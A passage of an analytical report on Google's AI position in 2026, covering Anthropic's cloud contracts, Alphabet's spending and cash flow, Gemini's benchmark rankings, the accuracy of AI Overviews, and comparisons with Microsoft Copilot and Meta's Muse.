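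Anthropic's obligations have since grown. It began disclosing details of its contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned stock-market listing. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that, under an amended version, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, and Google still has to provide most of the computing covered by the $121.3 billion.

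OpenAI rents some computing from Google Cloud, but Google is not among its main suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI had installed no TPUs by November 2025. At the time, Patel and colleagues named Meta as a large TPU customer and listed Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies whose future deals could add to Google's sales. They gave no contract size for Meta, so its orders are much less certain than Anthropic's.

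Some customers want TPUs in their own data centres. Google has to buy parts and build these systems before the customers pay, and most of the revenue is not due until 2027. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Kurian said that all the TPU inventory was for signed contracts, according to 网易's translation of the October call. Deliveries had begun, but much of the hardware had not yet shipped.

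### Does Google win either way?

Google also owns part of Anthropic. It agreed to hold no more than 15% of the company and to have no votes, according to Patel and colleagues. Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of non-public shares at the IPO price, but had not used it by early November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Any purchase would reduce what Anthropic can draw from a separate Google financing facility. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

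Ramzanali and Thayer conclude from such arrangements that "Google wins either way". If Gemini succeeds, Google sells Gemini, and if Claude succeeds, Google sells the computing and its shares in Anthropic gain value. Google does benefit in both cases, but it earns much less when Claude succeeds.

If a customer spends $100 on Gemini, and the sale is as profitable as Google Cloud as a whole, Google makes about $36. If the customer instead buys $100 of Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic spends about $48 on computing and keeps $8 as operating profit, based on the second-quarter results in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If 40% of the computing money goes to Google, Google makes about $7 on it at the same margin. A 15% holding would also give Google a claim on a little over $1 of Anthropic's profit, bringing the total to around $8. Anthropic would have to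 win more than $4 of new business for each dollar it took from Gemini before Google came out ahead.

The stake could be worth much more than this if Anthropic's profits grow, because a share price reflects the profits expected over many years. But Google would still have lost a customer of its own, and any storage or software sales to that customer.

Because computing capacity is short, Google may give up rental income when it uses its chips for its own products. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that running an Ironwood chip costs Google about $1.03 an hour. If Anthropic would pay $2 for that hour, using the chip for AI Mode would cost Google $2 in lost rent. In July, Google told investors that it allocated TPUs to developing its most advanced models first, ahead of Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese translation.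 Google was also renting capacity from SpaceX to serve large customers, although it admitted that this was expensive in the short run.

Anthropic needed the computing for products that compete with Google's. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic turned to Google, SpaceX and others because demand for its coding agent, Claude Code, and its office agent, Cowork, was unexpectedly high. Google sells its own coding tool, Antigravity, and was itself short of capacity for Gemini 4, so some of the chips that could have served Gemini's users were helping Anthropic keep its customers. If Google had refused, it would have had more chips for Gemini, but it would have given up the income without necessarily stopping Claude, because Anthropic could have bought more computing from Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX.

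Google would lose in several ways at once if Anthropic failed. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google equal about 22% of Google Cloud's $561 billion backlog. Alphabet's filings are little help in judging this risk. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found only four relationships that both sides named, none of them with Google.

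Alphabet has also promised to pay the rent on some data centres leased by other companies if the tenants can't. A large lease runs for 15 years or more, while the AI chips inside last four or five, so lenders worry that a young company will fail before the lease ends. Fluidstack, a small cloud company that looks after TPUs for Anthropic, found sites with the help of these guarantees. They came to $48.0 billion in September 2026, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, and Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

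If a tenant defaulted, Alphabet would get the building in return for paying the rent. That might be a good bargain during a shortage, since Google could use the building for its own work. But a large AI developer is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when the building would be worth least.

### Paying for data centres

Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on data centres, servers and chips, reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 114% more than a year earlier and 40% of revenue. Its operations generated $42.3 billion of cash, so free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter.

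Yet Alphabet reported a profit of over $26 billion for the quarter. The main reason for the gap is that accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. If $51.4 billion of equipment lasts six years on average, it reduces profit by only about $2.1 billion a quarter, even though the company has already spent the cash. Depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49%, and will keep rising as Google starts to use the equipment it has bought.

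Some of the shortfall in free cash flow was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine that quarter and put $3.2 billion into inventory, and much of the inventory money should come back when customers pay for their TPUs. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been close to zero. But spending is still rising. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter, and Gerut puts the expected figure for 2027 at $300 billion.

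Alphabet has turned to investors to cover the difference. In June it announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it raised $28.7 billion by selling debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares, and it bought back no shares.

Most of the cost is still to come. Alphabet has about $1.08 trillion of long-term commitments, according to Rijo, including $924.4 billion of purchases and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started. The purchases are not all for AI, since they include video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity. Purchase commitments were about $811 billion in June, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026), so in three months Alphabet added roughly twice as much in new commitments as it spent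 on equipment.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI pay

The usual argument that Google can pay for AI out of its search profits, while model-only developers depend on investors, was too simple by late 2026. Alphabet was selling shares to cover its spending, while Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised. Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

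Its commitments are far larger in relation to its income, however. EconoTimes reports $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments.

| | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $127.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| The same at an annual rate | $510 billion | $68 billion |
| Long-term commitments | $1,080 billion | $895 billion |
| Commitments in years of revenue | 2 | 13 |

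Anthropic can cancel, or has yet to meet the conditions for, $213.8 billion of its total commitments. The rest equals about ten years of revenue at the current rate, which it can pay only if it keeps growing quickly. Its computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the capacity it had ordered in advance (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If revenue fell, computing costs would take up a larger share of it, because the minimum payments would stay the same.

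OpenAI is harder to judge because it has not published accounts of this kind. AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total is based on the face value of contracts, which in some cases is an upper limit. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, and OpenAI may be able to cancel much of the total.

Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion. Google's $30 billion of conditional funding equals about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, so some of the revenue Google Cloud expects may be money that Google supplied.

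Borrowing at 9% puts Anthropic at a modest disadvantage. If Google could borrow at 5%, and both companies paid for their chips over five years, Anthropic's yearly payments would be about 11% higher than Google's. With hardware at 60% of the cost of an answer, that would make each answer less than 7% more expensive. Avoiding Nvidia's margin saves several times as much, and Anthropic gets most of that saving by using Google's own chips.

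A profitable parent was therefore only a modest advantage in 2026, when investors were eager to fund AI developers, but it would matter far more if investors stopped funding them. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, made $39.2 billion of operating profit in the third quarter and would keep making money if demand for AI fell. Anthropic would have to rely on its remaining cash and whatever its suppliers were still willing to lend.

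## How good Google's consumer AI is: the conflicting evidence

Search profits and cheaper chips let Google put AI answers in front of billions of people, but they don't make the answers good. Reports on quality seem to contradict each other. In November 2026, Gemini 4 models held the top three places in a large blind vote, while a year earlier European journalists had found serious faults in three quarters of Gemini's news answers. Both results can be right, because the name "Gemini" covers very different things. A subscriber can have Google's best model spend twenty minutes on a spreadsheet, while someone looking for a bus timetable may get a few unrequested sentences from a much cheaper model. User satisfaction is a separate matter, since people can like a wrong answer or resent a correct one that gets in their way.

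### Where the Gemini 4 models rank

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis (2026) says 60% of the index now comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers cannot easily train a model to pass them.

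Google climbed this index quickly. On 27 October 2026 its best entry was Gemini 4 Argon, with 50 points to 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. A day later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although only selected users could try it. By mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it. Gemini 4 Neon then came third with 61, one point ahead of Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Astra was second with about 62.

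Small gaps like this depend heavily on the choice of tests. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 53 points each on the previous version of the index. On the new version, Argon was seven points behind, though neither model had changed.

The index also gives little weight to some faults that matter a great deal to consumers. Avoiding made-up facts counts for only 5% of the score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second but gives it a "hallucination rate" of 59%, meaning that it guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't know the answer. If a model with that rate knew 60 answers out of 100, it would give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance 16 times.

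Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models from different years can be compared. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 166 for Argon in October and wrote that Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. Epoch AI's brief of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a record 174. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Argon's eight-point gap represents roughly seven months of progress. Google has since improved on Argon twice.

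In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the leaders, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

On the website Arena, a visitor asks a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Arena (2026) describes its text ranking as a test of "everyday chat". On 22 November, Carbon led that ranking with a rating of 1,527, followed by Argon and Neon, while Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. No OpenAI model was in the top ten, but GPT-6.2 Astra was only days old, and a new model needs a certain number of votes before it appears.

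The usual formula for such ratings gives the higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote as 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in ratings. With a difference of 25 points, 54% of visitors comparing the two models would prefer Carbon to Fable 5.2, so the first-place and eighth-place models are almost the same to an ordinary user.

Anthropic does better when the task is harder. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first for building web pages. It leads Carbon by 55 points, so it would likely win 58 of every 100 votes between the two. Its lead in the agent ranking is larger.

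Google's weakest result comes from GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis introduced in November. Its 206 tasks cover valuable specialist work such as chip design, finance and biology, and every model passes fewer than a fifth of them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) concludes that Gemini remains "decisively behind" Anthropic and OpenAI in nearly every field. The firm isn't just repeating an old opinion, since it admits it was wrong to predict Gemini's demise earlier in the year.

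| Ranking | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Best Gemini 4 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | First | Second (62) | Neon, third (61) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | About level with Fable 5.2 | Argon, 166 in October |
| Arena, everyday chat | Eighth (1,502) | Not in the top ten | Carbon, first (1,527) |
| Arena, web pages | First (1,824) | Fifth (1,766) | Carbon, fourth (1,769) |
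| Arena, agents | First (27.4%) | Seventh (13.9%) | Neon, third (18.3%) |
| GDPx | Second (16.4%) | First (19.3%) | Carbon, fifth (10.9%) |

Kan and colleagues think that people who praise Neon as the best model in the world are mostly responding to how pleasant it is to work with, because they don't set it problems hard enough to expose the difference. That may be true, but most consumers don't set hard problems either. For someone who wants a recipe or a polite letter to a landlord, the chat ranking is a more useful guide than a test of chip design. The chat ranking is also flawed, because visitors vote for the answer they prefer and usually don't check whether it is true.

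### The free product

All these rankings describe models that most of Google's users never use. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon has replaced Argon in the Gemini app, where it is available to people who pay for the Pro or Ultra plan. AI Mode runs on Google's cheaper Flash models, according to *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026). In September Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, 12 points below Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

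Google has a good reason to do this. Neon costs developers $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Suppose an AI Mode answer requires a model to read 10,000 tokens of web pages and write 500. At Neon's prices, that would cost 3.75 cents, three quarters of the 5 cents or so Google earns from an average search. A model at a tenth of the price would cost less than half a cent per answer. Google's own costs are lower than its list prices, but the ratio between the two models' costs would be similar.

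Google also couldn't use the settings behind Neon's rank for every Search query, because they are too slow and expensive. Neon generates about 110 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes about four and a half seconds, and at its highest setting it first reasons at length. On the Intelligence Index it averages 21 minutes and $6.44 per task, though those tasks are long and a simple question would take far less.

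A fair comparison would therefore compare the free Gemini app with free ChatGPT, but no major ranking does this. The major rankings use results from models run through an API with the developer's best settings, and leave out the search index, links and page layout that a consumer product adds.

Those additions can make up for a weaker model. In August 2025 *The Washington Post* had librarians score several AI tools' answers to 30 difficult questions. AI Mode came first with about 60 points out of 100, ahead of ChatGPT running GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, with 55. AI Overviews scored 46. With so few questions, the gap between the first two could easily be luck. The 14-point gap between Google's two products is less likely to be luck, and a difference in underlying technology is unlikely to explain all of it, since both could draw on the same index. AI Mode can run more searches and explain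 its answer at greater length, while an AI Overview has to fit above a page of results.

### How often the answers are wrong

In April 2026, *The New York Times* published an audit of AI Overviews by Oumi, an AI company. Oumi asked Google 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a public test in which each question has one short, factual answer, and used AI to mark the replies. AI Overviews got 85% right in October 2025 and 91% right in February 2026, after Google had switched them to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

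The second objection is reasonable. OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions because they were difficult for models, while many real searches are easy, so AI Overviews probably do better in everyday use than in the audit. But the questions were the same on both dates, so errors in the test cannot explain why the score rose.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. In February, more than half of the correct answers had links that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October. AI Overviews had become more accurate, but their links, which are meant to let readers check the answers, had become less useful for doing so.

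Even a low error rate produces many errors at Google's scale. The table uses the earlier estimate of 41 billion AI Overviews a week. The first row uses the error rate on SimpleQA, and the other two use assumed error rates for everyday searches.

| Share of summaries with an error | Wrong summaries a week | For someone who reads five a day |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.7 billion | One about every two days |
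| 1% | 410 million | One every 20 days |
| 0.1% | 41 million | One every 200 days |

The last column shows why a user and a regulator can disagree about the same product. At a 1% error rate, a person who reads five summaries a day encounters a mistake less than twice a month, probably doesn't notice it, and concludes that the summaries are reliable, while a regulator looking at all users sees hundreds of millions of mistakes a week.

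The harm also depends on the subject. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported on misleading medical advice in AI Overviews. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists recommend, since these patients struggle to keep up their weight. Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources, but it then stopped showing summaries for some searches about liver tests. The journalists were looking for bad answers, so their examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show that Google's "high confidence" test for showing a summary sometimes fails on questions where a mistake could be fatal.

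Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) studied health answers more systematically in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, using 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet (a short extract from a single web page), the two were inconsistent with each other in a third of cases. Only 11% of the AI Overviews included a safeguard such as advice to see a doctor.

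### The news study

Gemini's worst result comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the search chatbot Perplexity with questions about the news. They judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

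They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini's rate was 76%, about twice that of any other assistant. Most of the difference came from sourcing. 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, such as missing links or claims credited to the wrong outlet, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants.

Gemini's result was mainly a failure of the product, because an app's design largely determines whether it shows links and whether those links lead to the pages the model actually used. A better model would not necessarily have fixed this, so the result is compatible with a strong position in the model rankings.

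The study's design also made sourcing unusually important. The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which most people wouldn't do, and then graded how well the assistants credited it. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they want AI companies to credit and pay for their work. But all four assistants faced the same questions and judges, so neither point explains why Gemini did so much worse than the other three.

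The age of the data is a more serious limitation. The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. The 76% figure is good evidence that Google gave hundreds of millions of people a poor news product in 2025, but weak evidence about the Gemini app of December 2026.

### Are users satisfied?

AI Overviews did not make people more satisfied in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but did not annoy them much on average either. Some users may have liked the summaries about as much as others disliked them.

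A Pew Research Center survey in August 2025 found mixed opinions of AI summaries in search results. Of the Americans who had seen them, 20% called them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not very or not at all useful. Only 6% trusted them a lot. Respondents were judging search engines in general, which for most of them would have meant Google.

Lukewarm ratings are to be expected for a feature that appears unasked. People who open ChatGPT have already decided that a chatbot suits their question, but AI Overviews also reach people who wanted a particular website, and even a perfect summary gets in their way. If 70 of every 100 people who see a summary want an answer and 80% of them are pleased with it, while only 20% of the other 30 are pleased, overall satisfaction is 62%. A chatbot that gave the same answers only to people who had chosen it would score 80%.

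Users also compare Google's summaries with a list of links that they have trusted for years and can check for themselves, whereas ChatGPT's early users compared it with earlier chatbots, which were very bad. People may therefore forgive a mistake in a chatbot that would make them feel let down by Search.

AI Mode may be winning over some sceptics. John Battelle, who has written about search for decades, accused Google in the spring of enclosing the web, and still thinks it has. But by September 2026 he found that AI Mode had become "pretty good" at answering his questions, though he had heard it did less well with searches for products and for particular websites. This is only one writer's experience, but as a critic of Google he is unlikely to be biased in its favour.

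Stan reported in June that installations of DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that competes on privacy, were surging, while Google still handled 90% of searches. Google's share is the more informative figure, because people can install DuckDuckGo for free and without committing to use it. But the Bing experiment showed that people stay with a search engine for reasons other than satisfaction, so a high share doesn't prove that they like Google's changes to the results page.

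### Coming back and paying

People who are satisfied with a chatbot should return to it, spend time with it and, in some cases, pay for it. Usage is hard to compare because OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly ones. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and Gemini had 750 million monthly users. A weekly count would leave out many of Gemini's occasional users. The late 2025 poll of American voters used the same period for both and found that Gemini's audience was about 70% of ChatGPT's, a smaller gap than Gemini's reputation at the time would suggest.

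The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people spent about 11 minutes a day in the Gemini app in November 2025, more than double the figure for March. People usually spend more time in an app when they find it useful, but a good answer can save time, and a person who has to ask the same question three times spends longer in the app. Such a large increase in eight months is still hard to explain by poor answers alone, particularly as Google had just added a popular image generator.

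Paying for a product is the clearest sign that someone values it. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had about 50 million paying consumers, or one for every 18 weekly users. A comparable number for Gemini would be harder to interpret, because Google's AI plans include online storage. A family that subscribed only to get more room for its photos would count as a paying AI customer even if it had never opened Gemini.

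Claude is an even less suitable comparison. It doesn't come preinstalled on phones, so its users tend to be people who looked for a good model and have a lot of work for it. They would return to Claude and pay for it more often than the average Android owner would for Gemini, even if the two products were equally good. A fair test would be to follow people who tried both in the same week and see which one they were using three months later.

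### Distribution or a better product?

Some people attribute Gemini's growth to Google's reach, which they say allows a weaker product to win, while others say people came because Gemini improved. 2026 offers a rough test of these explanations, because Google's position in the model rankings and the size of its audience moved in different directions.

Google released no model above the Flash class between February and September. When Argon arrived, Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Yet the Gemini app's monthly audience grew by a third from February to August, while Google's best models fell further behind. That would not have happened if consumers chose chatbots by the rankings.

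This fits the first explanation, but it doesn't rule out the second. Google kept releasing new Flash models over the same months, and by September Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, 11 points more than the older and larger 3.1 Pro. Someone using a product based on Flash therefore got better answers than a paying customer could get in February, even as Google lost ground to its rivals. Such users compare Gemini with how it was the last time they used it and with what a search would have returned, and few outside the industry compare it with GPT-6 Astra.

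The most likely explanation combines the two. Free answers had probably become good enough for ordinary questions that further gains in quality did little to change people's behaviour, so placement had more effect. If so, Google should do worse where differences in quality are easy to see. Its third place in sales to developers is consistent with this, since developers compare models closely and have no default.

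Gemini 4 will test whether the quality of the best model matters to consumers. If it does, user growth should speed up after October 2026. Google was still reporting a billion users late that month, but Argon had been open to the public for only two weeks, and free users may benefit only when Google builds the same improvements into its cheaper models.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about several things that Google could measure but mostly doesn't publish, so better data would settle more of the argument.

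| What to measure | If placement carries a weaker product | If people value the product |
|---|---|---|
| Growth among people with no Google default | Much slower than on Android | About as fast as on Android |
| Return after a month, among people who have tried both | Lower for Gemini than for ChatGPT | Similar for both |
| Use after Google removes a button or default | Falls and stays low | Falls, then recovers as people look for it |
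| How people reach Gemini | Mostly through a phone's button or voice command | Mostly by opening the app or website |

Sensor Tower's late-2025 estimate bears on the last row. It found that twice as many Americans with Android phones used Gemini through the phone's operating system as through the app. That favours placement as the explanation, though people who used the built-in version might have been willing to open the app without it.

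The first row is the most useful. Google's figure of 100 million Gemini users on Apple devices is a start, but a single figure isn't enough to tell whether that audience is growing as fast as the one on Android. iPhones have also been a harder test of Gemini's appeal since September, when Apple released Siri AI. An iPhone owner who opens Gemini now passes over a capable assistant already on the phone, much like an Android owner who opens ChatGPT.

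For AI Mode, the comparison group could be people who use Edge on Windows, since they have to make some effort to reach Google. iPhone users would not work because Google is also the default search engine on iPhones. If Edge users who go to Google use AI Mode as often as Chrome users do, the default does not explain its use.

Without Google's help, an outside researcher could partly test whether people use Google's AI because they prefer its answers. Volunteers would ask their own questions and choose the best of the unlabeled answers from the free versions of Gemini, AI Mode and ChatGPT. The researcher would then compare their choices with the products they use at home. If 40% preferred Google's answers but 60% used its products, something other than the answers, such as placement, habit or the name, would explain the difference. If the figures were reversed, the reputation of Google's early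 chatbots would still be reducing use, and its distribution would not yet have made up for that.

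## Testing the distribution argument: Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's own figures cannot fully show how much of its gain in users comes from its reach and how much from a better product, but comparing it with other companies is a rough check. Microsoft and Meta should have gained about as much as Google if reach were enough to win users, and OpenAI and Anthropic should have stalled if AI developers could not succeed without reach.

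### Copilot in the office

Companies buy a Microsoft 365 licence, or "seat", for each employee, which includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in these programs, lists for another $30 per seat per month. It is hard to imagine better distribution for an office assistant, because customers already have a contract with Microsoft and store their documents there, and their staff use its programs all day.

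Microsoft (2026) reported 15 million paid Copilot seats in January, out of more than 450 million paid commercial seats. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, gives 20 million for the next quarter, and Microsoft's July results (Microsoft, 2026) give over 30 million. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives the latest total for Microsoft 365.

| Results published in | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 seats | Conversion rate |
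|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 450 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | 30 million | 450 million | 6.7% |
| October 2026 | No new figure | 470 million | 6.4% if Copilot seats stayed at 30 million |

Millward (2026) points out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Microsoft published no new Copilot total in October. If it had added another 10 million seats, the rate would have been 8.5%.

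For comparison, only about 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in February. Those users had already chosen to use ChatGPT, while Microsoft's total includes many people who have never tried Copilot, as well as shop staff and warehouse workers with little use for an assistant in Excel. If these workers held 150 million of the 450 million seats, July's rate among everyone else would be 10%.

A paid seat also doesn't guarantee a user, because the employer buys it. In July, Vivek (2026) reported in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* that far fewer people returned to Copilot each week than had a paid seat. But Microsoft told investors that month that weekly engagement was level with Outlook and Teams. According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), daily users then rose by nearly 50% in a quarter, to more than five times the number a year earlier.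 Microsoft gave no starting number, so the fivefold growth could have come from a small base.

Copilot has done worse with people who choose an assistant for themselves. Microsoft has put Copilot in Windows 11, which had a billion users in January 2026. Yet Windows Latest (2026), using data from the web-analytics firm Similarweb, found that Copilot received 1.1% of visits to AI assistants' websites, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT, 21% for Gemini and 2% for Perplexity, a start-up. The data leave out apps, so they miss both people who open Copilot from within Windows and people who use Gemini through an Android phone.

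In July 2025, 18.8% of Americans who paid for AI turned to Copilot first, compared with 12.8% for Gemini. By January 2026 Gemini was ahead, with 15.7% to Copilot's 11.5%. These are estimates by the research firm Recon Analytics, cited in *Recon*, Techmeme's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The number of paying users who chose Copilot first could still have grown over those six months, but only if the total number of Americans paying for AI rose by more than 63%.

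Microsoft's Copilot did better in a later YouGov survey, which asked American adults who had recently used generative AI which tool they preferred. Copilot's share rose from 5.2% in February 2026 to 8.2% in July, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. Gemini's share rose from 11.4% to 18.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 39.6% to 33.7%. The two surveys cover different groups, so their percentages can't be combined into one trend, but Gemini gained ground relative to Copilot in both.

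### Quality, price or other companies' models?

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, and ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of people with models from the same company, so weak models cannot have been the main reason for Copilot's slow start. But relying on OpenAI meant that Copilot's answers were unlikely to be much better than ChatGPT's. Companies therefore had to decide whether Copilot's access to their email and files was worth $30 a month per person.

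Many evidently thought the product wasn't good enough. Microsoft said in July that user satisfaction had doubled in three quarters, which is possible only if it started low. Paid seats doubled over the last two of those quarters, as you would expect if poor quality had been holding sales back.

Pricing is also consistent with the timing. Foley reports that many customers were getting Copilot at 20% to 40% off, or $18 to $24 a month. Microsoft also began selling E7, a $99 bundle that includes Copilot, security software and tools for managing agents. Some buyers may have wanted the bundle mainly for the other products.

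Over the same months Microsoft became less dependent on OpenAI. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), an economic study of AI companies that also supply their rivals, dates Microsoft's switch to using several developers' models to March 2026. By October, 90% of Copilot queries went through a mode that picks a model for each task. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calls models "an input" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Quality, price and the choice of models all changed at about the same time, so it isn't possible to tell from the seat numbers which mattered most. Microsoft's reach hardly changed, so it cannot explain why sales sped up.

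Distribution does seem to help Copilot with some people. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* measured how often people who use Copilot at work also use it at home. The rate was 79% among baby boomers and older people, many of whom have used Office for decades, but only in the high forties among Mac users. PYMNTS attributes this to distribution. The comparison is loose, because the two groups differ in more than their computers. Nearly half of the Mac users also used Copilot at home, even though they don't see it in Windows.

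Employers also have limited control over which AI tools their staff use. Epoch AI found that 36% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, many of them without getting access from their employer. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* (2026) found that people often discover AI tools at work but don't necessarily come to depend on them. Employees said the tool they couldn't do without was Claude, which doesn't come with office software.

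### Meta AI and Muse

Meta has even more reach than Microsoft. More than three billion people use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger every day. Meta put its chatbot, Meta AI, in these apps' search bars, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that the chatbot had a billion monthly users. The number is hard to interpret because a person looking for an old message can easily end up asking the chatbot instead.

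Muse is a better test of whether Meta can win active users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on 8 September, describes it as a personal agent that helps people with their goals and suggests ideas without being asked. In the next month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

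Fewer people were using Muse regularly. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million were giving it at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The difference may be people who only looked at something Muse had suggested. In October, Zuckerberg said that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it every day, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Meta's earnings call. That would be about 2.5 million people.

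A quarter is a high share compared with Gemini, which only about one in ten monthly users opened each day in early 2025. Muse's share is also harder to achieve because it counts everyone who ever opened an account, including people who had stopped using it. But early users tend to be the keenest, and few had had time to lose interest after six weeks.

Muse has few users compared with Meta's reach. Facebook alone had about 270 million monthly users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2023. Muse's accounts equal less than 4% of that number, and its daily users less than 1%. Muse also takes much more effort to start using than Meta AI, because people have to install a new app and connect it to their email, calendar or bank account before it is of much use. Meta can tell hundreds of millions of people about Muse, but its reach helps much less in getting them to complete these steps.

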